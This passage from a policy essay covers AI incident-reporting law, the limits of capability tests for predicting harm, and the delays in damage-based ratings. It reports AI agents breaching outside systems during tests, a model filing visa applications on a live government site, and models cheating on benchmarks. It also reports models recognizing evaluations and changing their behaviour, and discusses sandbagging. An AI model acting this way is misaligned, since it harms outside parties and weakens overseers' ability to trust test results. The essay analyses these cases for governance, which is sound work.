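The second condition excludes behavior during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this as ruling out the Hugging Face case, since the models were taking part in a safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and their reading fits the words better because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking and, as far as anyone knows, did not plan for the models to deceive it or attack a real company.

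The last condition, that the event demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the potential consequences of its actions, and that this breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But the law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of the routes to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had carried out such an attack against a real company. I would not expect two lawyers to agree on whether the breach met the condition, because the law gives no way to tell how much of an increase is material.

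Requiring all three conditions at once makes the category narrow. Suppose a developer's lawyer gives the first two conditions an 80 percent chance each and the last one 40 percent, and treats them as independent. The chance that the duty applies is then about 26 percent:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.256

The definition is also circular, which Arnold and Llerena consider the deeper flaw. A report is supposed to prompt an investigation, but the developer has to investigate before it can tell whether a model deceived it or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen, and so whether to file a report.

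### Was it reportable in Europe?

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but whether it had to is disputed. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers the attack, which caused no death, no lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and no clear harm to property or rights. The Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

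OpenAI filed no formal report about a later security incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. This uncertainty leaves developers considerable discretion over what to report.

The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta. In October the Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organizations during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or January, with fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. The companies could argue that the Act's exemption for research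 covers both incidents, which happened during tests. The Commission could reply that the companies failed to assess risk properly during internal research.

### Reporting events that are informative but harmless

OpenAI published its account within days of Hugging Face's announcement, so the gap in the law did not keep this breach secret. Other cases came out more slowly. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. No such breakout has clearly met the definition in the state laws.

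Arnold and Llerena propose basing reporting instead on how much an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. An event would qualify if it was unexpected, if it indicated advanced capability in a dangerous field such as biology or cybersecurity, or if it exposed a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. Either deception or loss of control would be enough for a report, but an event could qualify without them.

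They argue that a government would learn little from a law that requires reports only of mass casualties, since it would hear about those anyway. The argument is persuasive for catastrophes but less so for a single death, where an AI system's role could easily stay hidden.

Arnold and Llerena also want fuller reports. The existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, which can't show how much skill a break-in took. They would ask how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had, which safeguards were off, and how long it took to notice and stop the attack. An escape from a badly configured test environment is much weaker evidence of capability than an escape from a secure one. Tornado surveyors check how well a house was built for the same reason.

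Other proposals also cover near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its definition of an incident, and lists uses for the reports that include finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules about which data developers must keep, and trial arrangements that protect companies from penalties if they report early and candidly.

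California nearly had a broader law. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required reports within 72 hours of events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He may well be right, but lawyers would have had to argue whether the breach "demonstrably" increased the risk.

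### The case for a high bar

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover every security breach at an AI company. There are good reasons to exclude some events.

One concern is the volume of reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a week and an agent crosses a boundary in one of every 10,000. A law covering every such event would require 100 reports a week from that developer alone, and a small state office could easily miss the one that mattered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) accordingly emphasizes getting "actionable information" to the people who can use it.

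Writing reports also takes time from the staff trying to stop an attack, and a developer may have to send similar reports to several states, the federal government and the EU. SB 53 could reduce some of this duplication because it lets California recognize federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, according to the codified text published by CounselStack.

Confidentiality also matters because a detailed report about an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. SB 53 already forbids the Office of Emergency Services to include anything in its reports to lawmakers that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. However, Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' internal risk assessments, although the federal government is usually better placed to act on a threat to national security.

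These objections apply more to long, urgent reports than to short ones. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers send a simple notice at first and the details once the emergency is over, with periodic summaries for less serious events. They would reserve the narrow definitions for the most burdensome disclosures. This seems sensible. The threshold for reporting an event can be much lower than for restricting a model, because an unnecessary two-paragraph notice wastes a few hours, while an unnecessary move to a higher tier can delay a product or block legitimate users.

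### Changes since the breach

After the breach, OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53. The commentator Goryachev reports that the company cited its July disclosure and called the approach "reverse federalism", in which states regulate AI safety because no federal statute does. In Goryachev's paraphrase, OpenAI argued that public safety should rest on more than companies discovering their own failures. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports independent assessments and common transparency rules for leading developers.

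On September 18, Newsom ordered state officials to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by mid-November. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) required them to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", specifically including the recent ones. The order itself did not change what developers have to report.

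The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published its own recommendations in *Trust but Verify* on November 10. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. Companies choose and disclose their safety practices, and the state checks their claims, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had outlined. They conclude that California needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face breach was the most informative event of the law's first year, but in the state's view it did not have to be reported, which is awkward for a law meant to gather evidence.

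Newsom's officials delivered their recommendations eight days later. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, mandatory safety standards, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown. On December 1, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he planned another order to help agencies prepare for them, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the new legislature on "full incident reporting". The original definition remains in force until a bill passes.

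The federal government has also acted on incident reporting, so far without a statute. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and assigned an official to design a reporting process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the country's AI regulation.

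## How well does measured capability predict real harm?

Investigators could infer what OpenAI's models were able to do from a real event, the Hugging Face breach. Developers who set tiers by capability instead have to predict harm that hasn't happened yet from test scores.

### From a test score to an attack

Suppose an amateur wants to make a biological weapon with a model's help. An attack succeeds only if five conditions hold:

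- Elicited ability: the model can give correct instructions when someone gets the best out of it.
- Access: the amateur can obtain those instructions despite the safeguards.
- A willing user: someone actually wants to carry out an attack.
- Practical skill: that person can do the laboratory work.
- Weak defenses: nobody stops the attack or contains its effects in time.

A benchmark measures only the first factor. To estimate harm, a developer would have to multiply it by the other factors, much as in the earlier formula for expected damage. The probabilities below are invented, and each row assumes 20 willing users a year and defenses that fail half the time.

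| Case | Access | Correct instructions | Practical skill | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| New model, much better instructions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00045 |
| New model that can also coach a beginner in the lab | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| The same model with strict safeguards | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.009 |

In the second row, the instructions are nine times as likely to be right, which would be a large gain on a benchmark. But hardly anyone can carry them out, so the improvement adds only about four attacks in 10,000 years. In the third row, the model also removes the last big barrier, and the expected number of attacks rises a thousandfold, to nearly one every two years. A test of written instructions would give the models in the second and third rows the same score.

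The links also affect one another. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether coding agents can re-create specialized biology tools whose developers have withheld some details, sometimes to prevent misuse. An agent that succeeded would give its user a second dangerous tool, and a test of the agent's own knowledge of biology would miss this risk.

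### Novices in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Nobody knew whether a beginner could use the model's help to do the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this question so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers that might have blocked their answers. The five tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants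 received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, but even that could have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

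One of the models available was Claude Opus 4, which had helped people write much better weapons plans in Anthropic's own trial. The laboratory results suggest that better plans do not lead to equally large gains in hands-on lab work.

Experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) had expected a bigger effect. They predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and both estimates were too high.

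So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Participants also didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since attackers may have newer models, better tools and more practice.

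Similar models helped novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems that required no laboratory, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The 4.16 isn't strictly comparable with the 1.4, because the first measures accuracy on questions and the second measures success at laboratory tasks. But a developer who had seen only the computer study would probably have expected AI to help novices far more in the laboratory than it did.

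### Was it lack of skill or bad advice?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that the result was partly due to bad advice from the models, not just the novices' lack of hands-on skill.

One task required participants to choose pieces of DNA and join them. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), rather than 21 percent (12 of 56). If all 60 had started with a workable approach and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded,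 although people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory.

This matters because a better model can correct wrong instructions more easily than it can improve a beginner's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and they think new trials could find a larger effect. In November 2026 they still described these trials as future work, so the best laboratory evidence comes from models that are more than a year old.

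Inexperience may also be a weaker barrier than people assume. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Hong's trial gives their claim some support, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor.

Even a large effect in a new trial would not mean an equally large rise in attacks. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, forecasters would associate that with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The two figures would fit together if, for example, a quarter of the present risk came from people whom AI would make five times as dangerous,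 and the rest stayed the same:

0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2

### The software developers

METR's trials with programmers show how quickly a finding about real-world effects can go out of date. In the first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save them time, according to METR (2026).

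METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the newcomers, though both estimates are compatible with no saving. METR considers the data unreliable. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for that reason. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and the true saving was probably larger.

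METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had the same task, making a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot covered only one task. It also compared the two models only with each other, so it can't show how much either one adds to unaided work.

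The research organization Epoch AI looked for the effect in ordinary work. It found that on a small but growing share of their working days, contributors to OpenAI's Codex project produce code that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours to write without AI. The time estimates come from AI models, so they are weaker evidence than timed trials, but they support the same conclusion.

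The 19 percent slowdown usefully corrected the enthusiasm of early 2025, but anyone who still relied on it in late 2026 would probably underestimate AI. Careful trials are slow, and METR concedes that they often don't fit commercial release cycles. A developer that has to assign a tier this month will usually have current test scores but outdated evidence about what such scores mean in practice.

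### Weak elicitation and saturated tests

Tests can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, because a score depends partly on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities, a process called elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in the public log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

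Repeated attempts can make a big difference. If a model succeeds at a hacking task 10 percent of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 88 percent:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A tester who tries once will most likely see a failure. An attacker who can tell when a break-in has worked can keep trying.

Newer models have hidden abilities too. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of real biology experiments and asked them to choose the next step. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met only 40.8 percent of the criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they were not using. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them. People who learn to use the models better could therefore become more dangerous without any new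 release.

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. For example, models sometimes cheat in capability tests. AISI treats the number of cheating attempts it detects as a lower bound because its monitor may miss some.

A test becomes less useful once models get nearly everything right, a problem known as saturation. For example, Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench couldn't show how far its abilities went beyond that test. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines saturation in biology tests.

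Capability tests are best at ruling danger out, but they can no longer do this once they are saturated. If a model fails an easy test despite good elicitation, its developer can be fairly confident that it can't do the harder and more dangerous task. Once the model passes, the developer needs a harder test or has to rely on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold then called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. But it acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It did not rely on those assessments alone, and also published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage.

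### Models that recognize a test

Test results are useful only if a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. Recent models often recognize that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-release tests of models. In 96 percent of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

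A model may consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's audits. In 43 percent of transcripts, an AI judge found that Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction, so readers don't know how to adjust the results.

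peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured one such change in a quick experiment whose results the author calls tentative. On a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. A tester who saw only the 7 percent would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating without the line by a factor of almost five.

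Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose shifted its performance substantially, and telling it a false purpose shifted it substantially in the opposite direction. This may explain peralice's result, because the added line also revealed what the benchmark measured.

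These studies are about how models choose to behave, which is separate from what they can do. A model that recognizes a capability test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says models could sometimes do this when told to, but AISI had no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. The AISI report dates from December 2025, before the models that recognize tests most often. As a partial remedy, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes supplementing fixed tests with monitoring of models during training and in use.

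### The "normal technology" argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would doubt that even perfect capability tests could predict harm. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish capability from power. They argue that people became powerful by using tools, not through raw intelligence, and that an AI system's power likewise depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do.

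In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor again argue that a long causal chain separates a rise in capability from its effects on society. They say that both benefits and risks arise from deploying AI, not from developing it, so institutions have many opportunities to intervene and need to worry less about how fast capabilities improve. They apply this even to AI systems that improve themselves, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it. They would rather make society more resilient than try to keep the technology from people who might misuse it.

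Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day." The exam lacks construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure what people use it to predict. Reliability is another problem. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task without error only about 37 percent of the time. Kapoor, Narayanan and others have proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

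By this argument, the safeguards for risk tiers should depend less on a model's test scores and more on where people use it and what it can access. The hijacked AI tool in the Binance theft would be one example, since its access may have mattered more than its ability.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness, that reliability lags behind capability, and that institutions adopt AI slowly in areas where safety matters. But oliviahelens argues that they understate how large AI's impact will be.

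Unreliability holds back criminals less than businesses. A law firm can't use a tool that invents a court case in every tenth brief, but a criminal who can cheaply attack 1,000 companies may be satisfied if the tool works on ten of them. In biology, each failed attempt uses up more time and materials, so unreliability limits misuse more there.

Events in 2026 also cast doubt on the claim that risks arise only at deployment. The Hugging Face breach took place during a test, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In July, a model took unauthorized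 actions against real people during an AISI cybersecurity test, although no real-world harm resulted (AISI, 2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the controls around the models failed, and that they want to strengthen controls of that kind. This is a fair answer for the four Claude cases, where a correct configuration would have prevented the access. But they would then concede that developers need strong controls before release, and capability tests are one of the main ways to decide how strong those controls should be.

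The cyber results of 2026 are a harder problem for their view because few steps separate ability from harm. The user of an agent that can find and exploit a flaw needs no laboratory skill. Astra's attacks on a real browser and operating system were close to the harmful act. Slow institutions may make matters worse, because a hospital may need months to approve a new defensive tool, while criminals can use offensive ones without approval. Defenders still matter a great deal, though, as the emergency fixes for PHP showed.

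Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In an interview summarized by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor had argued that current AI systems were not technically on track to achieve general intelligence. The proof makes that claim harder to defend. It doesn't refute his other claim, that even capable systems gain real-world power only through human and institutional choices. A computer can check a proof without customers, permits or laboratory work, so mathematics shows how fast ability can grow when nothing outside the computer slows it down.

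### Which harms capability tests predict best

Capability tests predict harm best when the test closely resembles the harmful act and the user needs little skill. Attacks on software are the clearest case, especially when testers use real, well-defended programs. Even then, a test predicts whether a model can break in better than it predicts how much damage will follow, because the damage depends on what the attacker finds inside.

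Capability tests can show that one barrier to biological weapons is getting weaker, but they predict the number of attacks poorly. That number depends on how many people want to attack, whether they can do the practical work and how well society can respond. Test results can justify precautions, but they don't show that doubling a score doubles the risk.

Capability tests are least useful for harms that require little capability and depend mainly on how people use a system. Fraud with cloned voices, unfair screening of job applicants and emotional dependence on chatbots are examples. A company could cause more of any of these harms without improving its model, by giving it to ten times as many people.

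## How late does each kind of rating give its warning?

An imperfect capability test that leaves people time to prepare can be more useful than a flawless damage rating that arrives after the disaster it should have prevented. How late each rating comes depends on what has to happen before it can be made.

### The steps before each rating

A damage rating can't begin until people have used a model and somebody has come to harm. Somebody then has to notice the harm, trace it to an AI system and judge how serious it was before the developer can start on new safeguards. For a capability rating, the developer can train the model, work out how to draw out its abilities, test it, choose a tier and build the safeguards, all before release.

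Few of these steps have a documented length. The table gives some that do.

| Kind of rating | Case | Steps covered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Break-in at Hugging Face, 2026 | From the victim's announcement to attribution | 5 days |
| Damage | Espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, 2025 | From detection to public disclosure | About 2 months |
| Damage | Enderlin tornado, 2025 | From the tornado to its final rating | Over 3 months |
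| Damage | California's reporting law after the Hugging Face breach | From the announcement to a new definition | Over 4 months so far |
| Capability | OpenAI's Astra, 2026 | From "cannot rule out Critical" to Critical | 25 days |
| Capability | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, 2026 | From outside testers' findings to publication | 47 days |
| Capability | Claude Opus 4 in the novice laboratory trial | From the model's release to published results | About 9 months |

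The damage rows don't include the time between a model's release and the first harm that anyone recognizes, which may be the longest wait. It could last a day or ten years, and nobody knows in advance. The Hugging Face breach was also unusually easy to attribute, because OpenAI had records of its own tests and came forward. A criminal running a downloaded model would not keep such records or come forward.

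Capability ratings also have delays. METR (2026) dated its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23 and published them on November 9, after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the text. Testing can also fail to produce a usable answer. When METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR (2026) reported that its estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

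The decision can also lag behind the evidence. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared Anthropic's policy with an outside assessment of the company and concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR, which carried out the assessment, but took no part in it and did not see the unredacted version. Other outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

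A capability rating can give warning before any harm occurs, which a damage rating by definition can't. But if the tests miss an ability, the rating gives no warning of it, and the first sign may be an incident.

### What a clean record can rule out

Someone who prefers to wait for damage might point to a long record without any. Suppose people run an AI system a million times a day for 90 days and no catastrophe follows. If every run has the same small chance *p* of causing one, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record over *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

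(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 90 million runs:

3 ÷ 90,000,000 ≈ 3.3 in 100 million

That rate would produce about 333 catastrophes in the next 10 billion runs. The true number may well be zero, but even 90 million runs without a disaster can't rule out 333.

It takes a very long record to show that a system's catastrophes are acceptably rare. Showing that they happen in fewer than one in 10 billion runs would require 30 billion runs without a catastrophe, which would take 82 years at a million runs a day. A developer could finish in 30 days by running the system a billion times a day, but this would expose the public to the risk the developer was trying to measure. If the rate were one in 10 billion, those runs would cause three catastrophes on average.

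Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give a real example of misplaced reassurance. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before the disaster of 1986, and those flights helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. Nine clean flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent. (For so few trials the 3/*n* shortcut is slightly off and gives 33 percent.)

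The rule also depends on two assumptions that AI systems violate. The first is that runs are independent. Millions of runs share the same model, so a jailbreak that works on one copy works on all of them, and most users ask for similar things. If the 90 million runs covered only 1,000 distinct situations, *n* would be closer to 1,000, and the upper bound for a new kind of situation would be 0.3 percent.

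The other assumption is that the rate is constant. If the developer replaced the model on day 80, only the last ten days provide much evidence about the current one, and the bound becomes nine times as high. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous as users learn to evade its filters or connect it to new tools. This method works worst for an ability that no earlier model had, because the old record contains no attempts that could have succeeded.

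The rule ignores test results and everything else people know about the system. Statisticians can include that knowledge through Bayesian updating, which revises an initial estimate as evidence comes in.

### When one event outweighs the rest

A count of incidents gives each one equal weight, but losses from disasters tend to be very uneven. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 incidents in a year, of which 990 cost $10,000 each, nine cost $1 million each, and one costs $5 billion. The $5 billion incident accounts for 99.6 percent of the total loss. An investigator who examines 100 of the incidents at random has a 90 percent chance of missing it, and would then estimate the year's loss at around $19 million, too low by a factor of about 265.

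Waiting longer may not fix this. If incidents become a third as common with each tenfold increase in cost, those at each level add about 3.3 times as much to total losses as those at the level below (10 × ⅓). The average loss per incident then tends to rise as the record gets longer, because larger incidents eventually occur. Someone who added up AI-related losses on October 28, 2026 would have left out the $6.34 billion Binance theft, which came a day later.

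Capability tests don't show how often extreme events will happen either, but they can show that a model is able to cause one. For a loss that would outweigh all the others, this may be the only information available in time.

### How far AI moves in a year

Delay matters more when the technology changes quickly. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR's estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) show faster growth among more recent models. The last two columns of the table extend each trend by a year from the roughly five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time.

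| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | 5-hour horizon after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 35 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours |

If a regulator finishes a damage rating 12 months after a model's release, that model's horizon would therefore be between a quarter and a seventeenth of the current horizon. Safeguards designed around its abilities might be badly out of date.

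Forecasters have had trouble predicting how fast capabilities will grow. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

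The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while one plausible kind of error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is therefore more useful for judging how much a delay matters.

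However, equal proportional increases in time horizon don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth in earlier models' horizons. Above 30 minutes, where recent models' horizons are, difficulty rises more steadily with the logarithm of task length.

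Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a broader objection by comparing METR-style estimates with data on AI's work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the estimates implied. If Naam is right, a year's delay matters less than the table suggests for messy work such as research. The objection is weaker for hacking because a computer can often check whether an attack has worked, as it can with most benchmark tasks.

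### Weights that nobody can recall

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can add safeguards, restrict users or withdraw the model after an incident. It can't do this once it has published the weights, because anyone may already have a copy. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can also remove the safeguards that came with an open-weight model. A damage rating might still discourage new downloads or stop the next release, but it comes too late to withdraw the model that did the damage.

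Open-weight models trail closed models by only months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long they took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo. Epoch AI found that the lag on its general capability index has averaged four months since January 2026. The lag in cyber ability looks longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six or seven months behind closed models. In August, Semafor reported AISI's estimate of four to seven months.

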